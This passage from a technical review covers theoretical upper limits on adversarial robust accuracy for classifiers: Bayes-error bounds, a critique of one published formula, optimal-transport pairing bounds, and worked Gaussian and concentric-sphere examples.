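Some limits hold whatever the classifier's error rate, because they follow from how close the classes are. Zhang and Sun base theirs on the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve without an attack.

Under the first, strict definition, a classifier is robust at x only if it is also correct for every possible input near x. No classifier can meet this definition at, or within ε of, a point where the label is uncertain. With K classes, the resulting error is at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error, or twice the Bayes error for two classes. The strict definition is useless for Gaussian classes because both densities are positive everywhere, so every label is slightly uncertain and the limit on robust accuracy is zero.

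For the usual definition of robust accuracy, the limit is calculated by first blurring the data, spreading each input evenly over its allowed perturbations. All inputs within ε of the best boundary then count as errors, along with misclassified inputs further away. The printed formula can give a limit that is too low. For example, suppose the data are one-dimensional, the classes have means 2 and −2 and standard deviation 1, and ε is 1. Classifying by the sign of x gives a robust accuracy of 84.1%, but the formula gives a limit of 80.5%. This happens because the formula measures the probability of both kinds of error under the blurred distribution, although the attacker starts from inputs with the original distribution. Using the original density gives a limit of 84.1%.

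If the code behind the published results follows the printed formula, the reported bounds of 85.72% for Moons and 67.49% for CIFAR-10 may not be true upper bounds. The small gaps between them and the best certified accuracies would then be poor evidence that there is little room for improvement.

Bhagoji and co-authors (2019) derived a limit more directly using optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. If an input from one class is within 2ε of an input from the other, the attacker can move both to their midpoint. The classifier gives only one label there, so it misclassifies at least one of them. If a share s of each class can be paired in this way, and the two classes are equally common, robust accuracy is at most 1 − s/2.

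In the Gaussian example with ε = 1, the attacker can pair 31.7% of each class, so the limit on accuracy under attack is 84.1%, which is the exact optimum. On the concentric spheres, each point x on the inner sphere pairs with 1.3x on the outer sphere. When ε is below 0.15, no pairs exist and the length classifier is perfectly robust. At ε = 0.15, every point can be paired and the limit drops to 50%.

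When only a finite sample is available, the experimenter can pair points from different classes that are at most 2ε apart and find the largest set of pairs that share no points. The size of this set gives a valid limit on accuracy under attack for the sampled points, but that limit can be far too high for the distribution they came from. With 1,000 random points on each sphere in 500 dimensions, the closest two points from different spheres are about 1.46 apart. The sample would therefore give no limit on accuracy for any ε below 0.73, which is almost five times the ε at which the true limit drops to 50%.
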